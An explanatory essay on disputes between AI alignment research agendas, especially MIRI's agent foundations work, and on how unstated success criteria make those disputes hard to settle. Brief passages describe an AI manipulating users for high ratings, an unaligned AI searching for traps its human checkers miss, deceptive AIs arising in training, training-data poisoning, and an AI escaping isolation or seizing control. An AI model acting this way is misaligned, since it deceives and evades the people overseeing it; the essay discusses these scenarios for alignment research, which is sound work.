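# Unclear Success Criteria and the Disputes Between AI Alignment Research Agendas

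## Success criteria, and how to tell a dispute about goals from one about facts

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. People use the term in at least three senses. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines it simply as the problem of creating agents that do what their user wants. This is hard because nobody can write down in full what they want, and an AI trained on an approximation may satisfy it while serving people badly. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of an AI that is rewarded for users' reported satisfaction and learns to manipulate them into giving high ratings.

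A research agenda is a programme of work on AI alignment with its own problem statement, methods and measure of progress. Much of the argument has been about four agendas.

Agent foundations is theoretical work on reasoning, decision and agency, associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the kind of agent this work tries to understand, one that is part of the world it acts on, smaller than that world and made of the same material. The usual theories of rational action do not cover such an agent.

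Amplification uses a weaker AI to create a stronger overseer. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to several copies of the AI, and combines the answers. A new version of the AI then learns to imitate the result, and the cycle repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines amplification as repeatedly training a model to imitate a human who has access to that model.

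In reward learning, the AI infers the goal from people instead of receiving it in writing. Leike and colleagues propose a version in which a system learns a reward function (a rule that scores behaviour) by interacting with its user. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, then produces an AI that scores well on that function.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, a method that trains two AIs to argue against each other before a human judge who could not have found the answer alone. The method is a bet that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

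Researchers have argued for more than a decade over which alignment research agendas could work, often without anyone stating what would count as working. The lack of a definition may have caused these disputes, but people who share a definition can also disagree about how AI behaves, and the two kinds of dispute look similar to an outsider.

### Five questions

A success criterion is the condition an agenda or method must meet to count as having worked. To state one, a researcher has to answer five questions.

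1. How capable an AI must the method cover? The answer could be present systems, AI about as able as people, or AI far beyond them. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, wants more than one useful AI with a less than even chance of killing everyone, and less than a solution sure to hold up to the limits of physics.
2. With what confidence? A guarantee is an argument that a method is safe in every case its assumptions cover, however capable or adversarial the AI. The reference page *Security Mindset* asks that such arguments rest on as few assumptions as possible, each very certain, and the arithmetic shows why: ten independent assumptions at 95% each all hold together only about 60% of the time, while three at 99% hold about 97% of the time. A safety case, which argues from evidence that one system is safe enough for one use, usually claims less.
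3. At what cost? Some researchers insist on competitiveness, the requirement that an aligned AI cost little more, and do little worse, than an unaligned one. Irving and colleagues hope for debaters about as strong as an AI trained with no safety measures at all.
4. For how much of the problem? Demski and Garrabrant separate the engineering problem of building a learning agent from the problem of working out what it even means to build one. They work on the latter, so a complete success of theirs would still leave a great deal of engineering to do.
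5. For how long? A stopgap only has to improve the odds for a limited time or range of AI systems, and nobody claims that it is final.

An experiment can have a clear success criterion even if the agenda it belongs to lacks one. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, to see whether it could learn them almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. It did, using about twice the computation per question, and they considered their main goal achieved. But they used a hand-written program in place of the human who splits up the questions, and they acknowledged that the experiment did not test whether people can split up messy real tasks.

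As for whole agendas, Wei Dai observed in *AI Safety "Success Stories"* (2019) that researchers who say they are building "safe and efficient AIs" do not always mean the same thing. Dai collected the success stories they seemed to have in mind and compared them on points close to the five questions. In one, a superintelligent AI takes over the world and runs it according to human values. In another, a modestly capable AI helps a leading project with its research and extends its lead. Dai rates the safety work as very hard for the first and much easier for the second. The ratings are subjective, as Dai admits, and readers disputed several. One commenter made the more basic objection that the field was so young that most technical work would serve most of the success stories. If so, the choice of criterion would hardly affect researchers' daily work. The reply cited research on safe oracles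 (AIs that only answer questions), which seemed to aim at one specific story.

### The same numbers and a different verdict

Suppose a method prevents misbehaviour with 90% reliability in AI of about human ability, and with 5% reliability in superintelligence. Ana and Ben both accept these figures. Ana says the method does not work, because she wants a guarantee at every level of capability. Ben says it works, because he wants better odds for the systems that companies will build next. More experiments would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree on what the results would be.

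Carla shares Ben's criterion of 90% at human level, but she thinks the method's real figure is 30% because the tests behind Ben's number were too easy. A harder test would help resolve this disagreement. If the method scored 85% on it, Carla would have to raise her estimate.

Real disputes are rarely this clean, because people's goals often depend on their factual beliefs. Ana might want a guarantee because she expects AI to go from human level to superintelligence in a few weeks, before anyone could replace the method. Her demand is then a derived goal, which she holds because of a belief about the world and would drop if that belief changed.

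The forecast can do nearly all the work. Assume, crudely, that a gradual rise in capability leaves time to find a better method, so that only the 90% matters, and that a sudden jump leaves no time, so that only the 5% matters. If q is the probability of a jump, the method is good enough with probability

0.9(1 − q) + 0.05q.

That is 81.5% for q = 0.1 and 13.5% for q = 0.9. Ana and Ben could want the same future, agree on everything about the method, and still give opposite verdicts because they disagree about q.

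Dai found a similar pattern in the dispute over how much capability an aligned AI can lose to safety measures. Some researchers picture an aligned AI that has to compete with other AIs for resources and influence, and they worry a lot about any loss. Others picture a single AI that ends up with no rivals. They worry less, even though their plan seems to need a bigger lead. Dai's explanation is that they think one project could gain a large advantage early on. That project could accept some handicap, and later there would be no competitors left to exploit the handicap. So a demand for competitiveness may rest on a forecast about who will be ahead of whom, even though it looks like a basic standard.

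Not every goal is derived in this way. Ana might believe that nobody may gamble with everyone's life at any odds, in which case no news about the speed of AI progress would change her mind. Whether her goal is derived depends on whether she would keep it if her forecast turned out wrong, and a published argument often doesn't show that.

### Banning the word, and sorting the levels

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to tell whether two people disagree about anything besides a word. He calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means. In his first example, taken from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Some onlookers all agree on where the man and the squirrel went, but quarrel over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if going round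 means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

To apply the test, the parties stop using the contested word and look for a sentence that they still dispute and that was part of their original quarrel. If they find one, the quarrel had some substance. If they don't, it was about the word. Without the word "works", Ana and Ben agree on every sentence about the method's reliability, but they still disagree about a sentence like "a laboratory should spend the next two years on this method", which Ben accepts and Ana does not. If Ana's reason is her forecast, repeating the test leads them to "AI will pass from human level to superintelligence within weeks", which is a dispute about a fact. Chalmers also has a shortcut for questions of the form "what is X?", in which each side's meaning gets its own subscript. Works₁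 could mean near-certain safety at every level, and works₂ could mean better odds at human level. The parties then have to find something to disagree about in those terms.

Many disputes are only partly verbal. Agreement can also be merely verbal, when two people accept the same sentence because they understand it differently. Dai's researchers, who share a phrase about safe and efficient AIs, may be an example. Sometimes a good deal depends on what a word covers, and Chalmers mentions "murder" in law and "torture" in politics. The same seems true of "safe" when a company applies it to an AI it is about to release.

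The test of banning a disputed word can fail when no other words can express the disagreement. If "good" were a language's only moral term, banning it would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare and confined to very basic concepts, but a dispute over what researchers should aim for could well end in one. If Ana and Ben's disagreement comes down to the word "should", they might be unable to state it once that word is banned too, even though it remains unresolved.

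Larry Laudan, in *Science and Values* (1984), separates disputes over facts, methods and aims. Whether AI capability will jump is a dispute about facts. Whether success with a weak AI is evidence about a strong one is a dispute about methods, meaning the rules by which researchers judge a claim. Whether to seek a guarantee or a stopgap is a dispute about aims. *Disagreements about Alignment* (2022) treats the question about evidence from weaker systems as perhaps the field's biggest obstacle. Optimists expect that whatever aligns weaker AI will align AI as capable as people. Researchers at the other extreme think success on weaker AI is no evidence at all, so one group could announce a solution that the other had no reason to believe in. Researchers can now test far more capable systems than existed in 2022, but anyone who doubted then that results would carry over to stronger systems can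 raise the same doubt about the next ones.

Laudan was attacking an older picture in which scientists settle disputes over facts by appealing to shared methods, and disputes over methods by appealing to shared aims, but cannot settle disputes over aims. Lugg explains in *An Alternative to the Traditional Model?* (1986) that Laudan thought people could argue rationally about aims too, because an aim may be unattainable or may clash with the values implicit in practices the person endorses. For example, someone could tell Ana that the kind of guarantee she wants is impossible, or that she already flies on planes without one.

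Lugg was not persuaded that this made a new theory, and two of his objections also apply here. He asks whether the lack of any known method for reaching an aim shows that the aim is unreachable. For Ana's guarantee, it does not. He also separates constraint from justification, since facts can rule out some aims without determining which of the rest to choose. Ana's forecast may rule out a stopgap, but she could still ask for a ban on building superintelligence instead of a guarantee. So even a goal derived from a belief usually depends on something else as well.

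Patrick Suppes, in his *Review of Larry Laudan, Science and Values* (1986), liked Laudan's general view but complained that he called for empirical research on the aims of science and then supplied short lists of examples instead of detailed case studies. Alignment disputes need case studies too, because assigning a dispute to one of the three levels is guesswork until someone has closely read what the parties wrote.

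### Reasons for assuming the worst

Alignment researchers often make a worst-case assumption, meaning they assume that whatever could go wrong in a setup will go wrong. This is sometimes a pessimistic forecast, as it sounds to an outsider, but researchers also have other reasons for it. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the amplification paper, distinguishes several reasons for the assumption and argues that people confuse them, as he had done himself shortly before writing it. The distinction matters when a critic calls a scenario far-fetched, because each reason requires a different reply.

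Sometimes an opponent is searching for a way to cause the failure. If ten clever people check an unaligned AI's proposals for hidden traps, the AI will probably find a trap that they miss. Even if harmful actions are a tiny share of all possible actions, the AI is searching for exactly those, and blocking only some of its routes to them achieves very little. A critic can't dismiss a harmful action as unlikely just because it is strange, since a powerful process is selecting for strange actions like it. The critic has to show that there is no such process, or that the harmful actions do not exist or are too hard to find.

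In other cases nobody is looking for a way to cause failure, but most of the possible outcomes are failures. Shlegeris's example is the argument that training can produce a deceptive AI in more ways than a robustly aligned one. Training adjusts a network bit by bit to do better at its task, not to cause harm, so the risk depends on how common the bad networks are. If half of the networks that training might find were aligned, people would have a 50% chance of surviving, whereas leaving half the routes open to an intelligent opponent is about as bad as leaving them all open. The reply to someone who calls this kind of scenario far-fetched is to deny it outright, then argue about the actual proportions.

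A cryptographer may assume that an eavesdropper reads every message even though she doesn't believe it, because a code that is secure under that assumption will also be secure in every milder situation. Similarly, some alignment researchers design training schemes as if nobody had tools for looking inside a network, because they want a method that doesn't depend on such tools. They can agree with a critic that the assumption is pessimistic and still work from it, as long as it hasn't made the problem impossible. Critics with a background in machine learning suspect that such assumptions often do make the problem impossible.

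Shlegeris also describes patiently eliminating small risks. For example, a terrorist might get a job labeling an AI's training data and poison it. He does not think this is likely, but he guesses that a hundred other scenarios are about as plausible. If a hundred such scenarios each had an independent 1% chance, the probability of at least one happening would be about 63%. So this scenario is worth preventing even though it probably won't happen. Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, added the general point that people's plans tend to be too optimistic.

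The last reason concerns where effort makes the most difference. Let x be the amount by which progress in alignment exceeds the difficulty of the problem, and suppose that the chance of success p follows a logistic curve, which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and so dp/dx = p(1 − p).

The second expression is the value of a little more progress. It equals 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same progress is about twenty-five times as valuable at 50% as at 1% or 99%.

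The argument goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. In his dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a security expert declines to help a careless company that is building trading drones. The odds against the company are 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but its chance of success would still round to 0.0%. She would gladly help a project with a 15% chance, where the same improvement in the odds would raise the chance to about 47%.

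A researcher who thinks success is likely should work on scenarios worse than she expects, and Shlegeris thinks many prominent researchers do so for this reason. One who thinks success is very unlikely should work on scenarios better than she expects. Either can agree with the critic that her scenario is improbable and reply that her work matters most there. Her choice of scenario is a derived goal, because it changes with her estimate of p. The formula also leaves out how many people already work on a scenario and how much progress a year of work on it would bring.

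Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris credits at the end of his post, reduces the list to two questions: when people should believe that things will go badly, and when they should focus on the cases where things go badly, whatever they believe. Having an opponent, or a range of options that is mostly bad, is a reason to believe things will go badly. The cryptographer's reason and the logistic one are reasons to work on the bad cases. Evidence that a disaster is improbable counts against someone who predicts it but does little to weaken the cryptographer's position. A critic who cannot tell which of the two he is addressing may bring the wrong evidence.

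### Which AI people have in mind

Shlegeris has also pointed out that researchers picture AIs of different capability when they talk about alignment. Some think of wildly superintelligent systems and others of systems about as capable as people or weaker, and these pose different problems. A superintelligence would understand what people want, because it could answer any precisely stated question about human values, but it might not care. Its plans for gaining influence could be too subtle for people to notice, and its reasoning might use concepts that no human can understand. An AI of roughly human ability is easier to understand, but it may not know which inputs would make it misbehave. A method that relies on the AI's knowledge of itself could therefore work on a superintelligence but fail on a weaker system.

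He traces the different pictures partly to beliefs about how AI will develop. A researcher who expects gradual progress may think it enough to align systems slightly smarter than people, which can then do the next round of alignment research. Carlsmith takes a similar view in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He regards AIs of intermediate capability as the most direct responsibility of human alignment researchers, and he worries less about them than Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Shlegeris accepts Yudkowsky's attitude to intelligent opponents but is less inclined to expect a sudden takeoff. He gives less weight to the scenario in which an AI becomes superintelligent during training and escapes from an isolated computer through unknown physics. He thinks such an AI would probably just wait for its developers to connect it to the internet.

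Researchers also have different pictures because they fear different things. Some fear that AIs will take control of the future. Others fear that AIs will give persuasive answers instead of honest ones, so that people never get the help they could have had. This second fear mostly concerns AI of about human ability. The fear of losing control can concern that AI or a much stronger one, depending again on how fast the researcher expects capability to rise.

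Other researchers reply that the core of the problem is the same at every level and only the damage from failure grows. Shlegeris called the definition of alignment behind that reply reasonable, but not the one everybody uses, so this disagreement is at least partly about what "alignment" means.

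## Agent foundations and the question of what it should deliver

People evaluating agent foundations had trouble finding out what it should produce. Most of the argument was about one part of it, highly reliable agent design (HRAD), which seeks a principled account of how an AI should reason and decide. Soares and Fallenstein set out MIRI's programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They wanted HRAD to show how to build an AI that reliably pursues any given goal. Other parts of their agenda dealt with choosing a good goal and keeping an AI correctable when its designers have made mistakes.

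### Four gaps in the theory of reasoning

In each of HRAD's four main topics, Soares and Fallenstein found that the standard theory leaves out something a real AI would have to deal with.

One topic is induction, or learning about the world from observations. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that receives a stream of bits and predicts the next one. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. But this learner is outside the environment it predicts, whereas a real AI is part of its world and should only consider worlds that contain it. Nobody knew how to define that set of worlds or measure simplicity within it.

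Ordinary probability theory also assumes that a reasoner sees every logical consequence of what it believes. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box containing a complicated Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone could know the whole mechanism and still be unsure which chute the ball will take, because working it out is too hard. They call this logical uncertainty, and they knew of no satisfactory theory of what probabilities such a person should assign.

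Another problem is how an AI can reason about a successor more intelligent than itself. An AI that designs such a successor can't work out in advance everything it will do, or the successor would not be more intelligent. The designer has to trust the successor on general grounds, perhaps that the successor reasons as it does and that its own reasoning is sound. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is an obstacle to this, because a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An AI that relies on such a system therefore cannot use it to prove that a successor's identical system is consistent.

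The simplest puzzle comes from decision theory, in which an AI plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Under standard causal reasoning, the AI compares its options while holding the copy's move fixed. Defecting earns it 5 instead of 3 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects. So the AI defects, the copy does the same, and each gets 1. But two copies of one program can't make different moves, so the only possible results were 1 point each or 3 points each.

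Soares and Fallenstein point out that if the AI assumes a copy will do whatever it does, it still needs a way to tell what counts as a copy. The other player might run the same algorithm in another programming language, or make the same move only 98% of the time. If there is a 98% chance of a match whichever move the AI makes, cooperating is worth 2.94 points on average and defecting 1.08. But that calculation assumes that the other player would have moved differently if the AI had, and a theory would need a rule for when that is true. The same question comes up outside games, because people and other AIs will often act on predictions of what an AI will do.

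### Why MIRI wanted the theory first

None of this work looks much like making an AI safe, and Soares and Fallenstein's case for it begins with the limits of testing. They cite an experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator. The search turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found that solution in a simulation that included only the features people thought relevant. They argue that a smarter-than-human AI would find stranger solutions with worse consequences, so good behaviour in tests, plus a feeling that it will continue, is not enough.

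They also wanted to understand exactly what problem the AI should solve and why a particular AI would solve it. Their model was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move in the way that each step of a calculation determines the next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of moves and replies. Nobody can build that player, but the description shows what practical chess programs approximate. HRAD was an attempt to do the same for intelligence in general. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that engineers have often built things before anyone had the theory, but they thought this unacceptable where mistakes could kill people.

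The programme had stated targets on a small scale. Each topic came with a formal problem, and Soares and Fallenstein cited an existing formula, which scores how well an agent does across many environments, as the type of answer they wanted. But they were much less specific about how solving a problem would lead to a safer AI, and much of the later argument was about this gap. They wrote that explaining why a practical system solves the abstract problem would have to wait until such systems existed.

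### Five papers and two grants

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, reviewed the work in 2016. At its request, MIRI sent five of its best recent results, all on HRAD. Four concerned logical uncertainty, and one concerned how a computer system can reason about computations like its own. MIRI had written up four of the five as papers, and each paper was read by two of the funder's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei). The funder also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, on logical induction, and presented it in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran the funder's programme on AI risk. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, especially its relevance to safety.

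The reviewers had to judge how relevant the agenda was to reducing risk and how much progress MIRI had made on it. The advisers mostly doubted that solving the problems would be crucial, and they agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning (training large neural networks) produced transformative AI within 20 years. Most reviewers thought the papers were nontrivial but unimpressive, with one notable exception. Overall, the funder compared the output to one to three years' work by a bright graduate student without a supervisor.

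MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress. Soares, then its executive director, gave one paper an 8% chance of seeming good to outside reviewers on its own, and another paper a 20% chance. He later said that the proofs in these papers were easy, and that one had taken less than a week. He was impressed instead by an observation behind them. A reasoner should learn both from the logical relations between mathematical statements and from patterns among statements that merely look alike, but the obvious ways of getting either ability rule out the other. He thought the reviewers had mostly graded the proofs, and accepted that this was reasonable, since it is hard to tell afterwards how difficult an insight was. Still, MIRI and its reviewers disagreed about what makes a good paper in the field.

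Some readers suspected that the choice of advisers was biased. One pointed out that all four had a background in machine learning or favoured alignment methods based on it. Another replied that Christiano had started out on MIRI's approach and knew it better than anyone else outside MIRI. He was also the adviser most optimistic about MIRI's work, so such a bias does not explain much in his case.

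Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite what it called "strong reservations" about the research. It was unsure of its own assessment, wanted a variety of approaches in a small field, and credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early and in detail. Part of the money was compensation for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It expected that renewing the grant after two years would require an easier-to-evaluate case for the research's relevance, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit.

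In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy hadn't previously found anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's work. It had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

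The new grant was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the old one, but Open Philanthropy was still sceptical about the value of the research. The review answered a doubt about technical quality, but the published reasons included no better explanation of how HRAD would make an AI safe. The funder had only become more confident that the work had some chance of being extremely valuable. That is a sensible reason to fund research, but it leaves open what the research has to achieve. In the meantime, two observers had bet $1,000 on something they could both check, which was whether Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of MIRI would be more favourable. The sceptic lost, and the money went to MIRI.

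### Dewey's case for HRAD, and his doubts

Dewey published his own assessment in 2017. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for HRAD, but the drafts did not seem to capture MIRI's views and did not persuade the staff, so he gave a simpler argument instead. On this argument, advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. Designers who lack a satisfying description of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic, so they should start by working out such a description. The argument includes no example of a specific failure that a specific HRAD result would prevent.

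Dewey agreed that the existing theories were unsatisfying, mostly for MIRI's reasons, but doubted that better ones would fit the AIs people were going to build. He knew of no case where a complete axiomatic description of an AI had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real system. The closest example was AIXI, an idealised agent that extends Solomonoff's learner to choosing actions. Two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired them, but MIRI was hoping for much more than inspiration. He also thought that a practical system might not be able to approximate such a theory without losing the properties that made it attractive.

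He counted AI researchers' lack of enthusiasm as further evidence against HRAD, though he gave a counterexample to this reasoning himself. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was an important advance in philosophy, even though few professional philosophers championed it.

Dewey thought that if HRAD matured and people did little other alignment research, there was about a 20% chance that HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI when advanced AI first became possible. He lowered this to about 10% because he expected other research to provide much of the same help, especially research on training AIs to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A 10% chance is low for work that MIRI thought close to indispensable, but it can be a decent bet for a funder, and Dewey was happy to support some HRAD because few others would.

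Soares called Dewey's summary decent but made changes that affect what HRAD has to deliver. He wrote that mistakes that seem small early in the design can make an AI extremely hard to align later. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the C programming language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length, which still causes security holes. He did not think an AI's code had to be free of bugs or literally proven safe, so a critic who took HRAD to promise a strict guarantee was criticising something he had not promised. If a careful team failed, he expected it to get stuck before building advanced AI, or to see that its AI was misaligned and not know how to fix it in time.

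Dewey asked which failures HRAD was meant to address and was told that its research topics usually don't pair simply with particular failures. A better understanding of counterfactual reasoning (reasoning about what would happen if an agent did something it will not do) should help with several problems at once, including deception and unstable goals. Soares cited Shannon, Turing and Bayes as precedents because their theories have been useful throughout computer science.

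One commenter suggested that a mature HRAD might help with part of an AI in the way temporal logic helps with part of a program. Programmers whose software runs several processes at once use temporal logic to state requirements, for example that a process waiting for a resource will eventually get it. The logic covers only one aspect of the program, but it makes that aspect much easier to get right. This is far less than the complete description Dewey had in mind, and his main objections do not obviously apply to it.

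Another commenter thought the alternatives to HRAD looked better only because fewer people had criticised them. Christiano replied that his proposals were concrete enough to write as code, which made them easier to criticise, and that the problems people found in them would also come up for MIRI's approach.

### Rice's three versions of success

In 2020 Issa Rice reviewed these debates and concluded that it wasn't clear what people were disagreeing about. Rice set aside the mild view that HRAD is interesting and adds some value, and identified three possible justifications for calling it the top priority in alignment research.

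On the first account, HRAD is for deconfusion. Becoming less confused about things like counterfactual reasoning helps researchers notice, explain and avoid safety problems, even if they don't end up with a precise theory. The crux is whether an imprecise theory can help align a real AI.

On what could be called the construction account, researchers look for a theory of rationality precise enough to let them build an agent from the ground up and understand it. Critics can argue either that no such theory exists or that one exists but would not help.

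On the prediction account, researchers look for a theory that lets them roughly predict how any agent will behave, including one that somebody else made with opaque machine learning. The crux is whether anyone can find such a theory.

The construction and prediction accounts are easy to confuse because both ask for a precise theory. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separate them with a little logic. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict, to their satisfaction, how AI system x will act. The construction account needs a theory that makes this true:

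∃x P(x), "there exists an x such that P(x)".

The prediction account needs a theory that makes this true:

∀x P(x), "for all x, P(x)".

To establish the "there exists" statement, researchers need only one design, and they can choose one that is easy to understand. A single incomprehensible network refutes the "for all" statement but not the "there exists" statement. If a company has trained a network n, its engineers want P(n), which follows from "for all" but not from "there exists". If MIRI had only the construction theory, somebody would still have to persuade the company to build the understandable design instead of n, and the company would ask what that costs. So the construction account depends on the understandable design being competitive, or on a single project having a big lead, in a way that the prediction account does not.

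Rice joined the accounts into one formula for the claim that HRAD is the top priority:

A and (B or (C and D) or E)

- A: alignment research that works directly with machine learning is not promising.
- B: even an imprecise theory of rationality helps to align AI.
- C: researchers can find a precise theory of rationality.
- D: they can use a precise theory to help align AI.
- E: they can find a precise theory that predicts the behaviour of any agent.

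In the worst case, two people have to settle all five. If they agree that A and C are true and that B and D are false, the truth of the whole formula still depends on E. But if they agree that A is false, they can stop, because the formula is then false. Dewey thought it about 75% likely that other research was more promising than HRAD. If we read this as a 75% chance that A is false, the formula is at most 25% likely to be true, whatever anyone thinks about theories of rationality. Dewey himself wrote that his disagreement with MIRI might really be about how feasible the other options were.

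Not everyone accepted Rice's choices. One commenter thought that deconfusion and construction were roughly right, but that nobody would have a predictive theory in the critical period when advanced AI was new. Another called prediction too ambitious because no general method can answer questions about the behaviour of arbitrary programs, so a theory would need at least some restrictions on the agent's design. Rice had doubted that people at MIRI held the prediction account, and suspected that it was mostly a critics' reading. But the alignment researcher John Wentworth said he was mainly working towards a predictive theory and expected to succeed. He thought such a theory would be enough to make HRAD the top priority, though he did not think it was necessary. He later compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics. Physicists could in principle calculate everything from quantum mechanics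 instead, but in practice they could predict very little that way.

A further commenter rejected all of the options because they start from HRAD and work forward to its results. One could instead start from an aligned AI, subtract everything mainstream research will do anyway, and ask which of the remaining problems people can already work on. HRAD might come out on top of that list without producing a theory that can be used to build or predict anything. Rice and Manheim's later paper allows for a weaker case of this kind, that HRAD is useful but not the top priority. They also record an objection from Wei Dai, who had stopped working on decision theory partly because it might speed up AI capabilities more than safety.

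### Momentum and fitness

Richard Ngo, another critic, had tried in 2018 to identify one belief underlying the whole dispute. He called it "realism about rationality", the attitude that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can write an exact equation for momentum and prove things about it, but biologists can't write a simple equation for an organism's fitness, because fitness depends on its whole body, its genes and its surroundings. To people with this attitude, certain ideas seem natural, such as an ideal decision theory or a simple framework that describes all intelligence. Ngo didn't share the attitude, because intelligence in people, animals and neural networks looks messy, and he thought this disagreement explained much of his scepticism about agent foundations.

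Abram Demski, then working on agent foundations at MIRI, denied that realism about rationality was his crux. He thought rationality was more like fitness in biology than momentum in physics, and doubted that giving up realism entirely would much change his view of MIRI's research. Biologists can't write down the fitness function, but they would be much worse off without the theory of evolution, and Demski wanted a comparable theory for agents.

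The alignment researcher Rohin Shah then split MIRI's position into three beliefs: that people can learn more about ideal reasoning, that this will help them build AI they understand better, and that it will happen in time to affect real systems. He agreed about learning more, somewhat agreed about building, and disagreed about the timing. Demski was also pessimistic about the timing, but he was so pessimistic about managing without the theory that he worked as if there would be time. His choice of research is therefore a derived goal that depends largely on how badly he expects the alternatives to go.

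Shah's own doubt was about the precision of theories of rationality. A programmer can write "x + y" without thinking about how the machine adds. People can stack many such layers of abstraction, but only if each layer is almost perfectly dependable. With an imprecise theory, they can reason about things directly related to it, as when doctors infer from evolution that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria, but Shah thought they could rarely reason two levels beyond it. He expected theories of rationality to stay imprecise, and he understood MIRI's plan to require two steps, from the theory to machine learning and from there to advanced AI.

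One participant objected that people have built companies on shaky theories of management and a government on the theory of liberalism. Shah replied that these were impressive cases of going one level up. Demski answered that a security argument needs only a few assumptions that are each very likely, not a theory that is accurate about everything. Shah responded that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build, and he thought nobody could be very confident in assumptions about that system. Shah seems right, especially about a theory whose authors have not said what kind of system they expect.

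Shah at one point said the crux between him and Demski was whether a sufficiently precise theory exists. He then took back the word "crux", because changing his mind on that question would be a big update but would not change how valuable he thought more MIRI work was. They had found a real disagreement about the world after a long and careful exchange, but it did not explain why they valued the research differently.

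Ngo also later restated the original point as a question of how much people can learn about the AIs they will have to deal with by studying the limiting case of perfect rationality. Demski partly agreed, but he objected to counting logical induction as a study of that limit, because it is meant to describe reasoners with limited computing power.

### What a stated deliverable would have changed

If MIRI had committed itself to one of Rice's accounts in 2014, critics would have known which arguments to bring. Dewey's complaint that nobody had used an axiomatic theory to repair a real AI is a serious objection to the construction account, and a much weaker one to deconfusion. Ngo admitted that some of his past criticisms had missed what HRAD researchers cared about. He put this down partly to the lack of a clearly laid-out position, which left critics to clarify the view before they could rebut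 it. There is also a small sign that a stated target can win over a sceptic. One commenter on Rice's analysis listed three possible products of theoretical research:

- a practical algorithm with a proof, or something close to one, that it is aligned
- a practical algorithm that resembles an impractical one with a proof
- enough theory to model every way an AI could fail

A critic of HRAD replied that he was more optimistic about this work, because the plans concerned the AI people would eventually build.

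MIRI had some excuse for not specifying in advance what its research would deliver. As one of Rice's commenters said, it is hard to describe what becoming less confused will look like while one is still confused. Shannon could hardly have promised his account of chess in advance. But this difficulty excuses only researchers who hold the deconfusion account, and it makes their progress harder for anyone else to judge.

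Stating a deliverable for agent foundations would not have settled whether a precise theory of reasoning exists, or whether it would apply to networks that people train without designing their reasoning. By the end, Demski and Shah had mostly clarified their terms but still disagreed on both questions. Even with a stated deliverable, they would also have kept disagreeing about the prospects of everyone else's research.

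MIRI itself eventually moved away from agent foundations. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) quotes its reason, which was growing pessimism that the work would produce significant results soon enough. That fits the warning about deep learning that Open Philanthropy's advisers had given in 2016. In giving this reason, MIRI did not concede that the theories are impossible.

### Agent foundations in 2025 and 2026

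Other researchers have continued the work. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) describes it as an attempt to understand a real phenomenon, agency, by almost purely mathematical means. Altair had worked on it for a little over three years without finishing a theory, and thought that one might take several more. Altair insisted that the purpose was to reduce the risk from AI, and said the eventual theory should make testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

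Critics in the comments asked why there were no experiments. One wrote that humans and language models are already available to test on, and that most elegant mathematics has no practical use. A defender replied that many of science's basic concepts, including Turing machines and information theory, came from thought rather than experiment. Altair answered that there was nothing to test yet. That is fair for a while, but without a date or a milestone, an outsider can't tell whether the work is progressing slowly or not at all.

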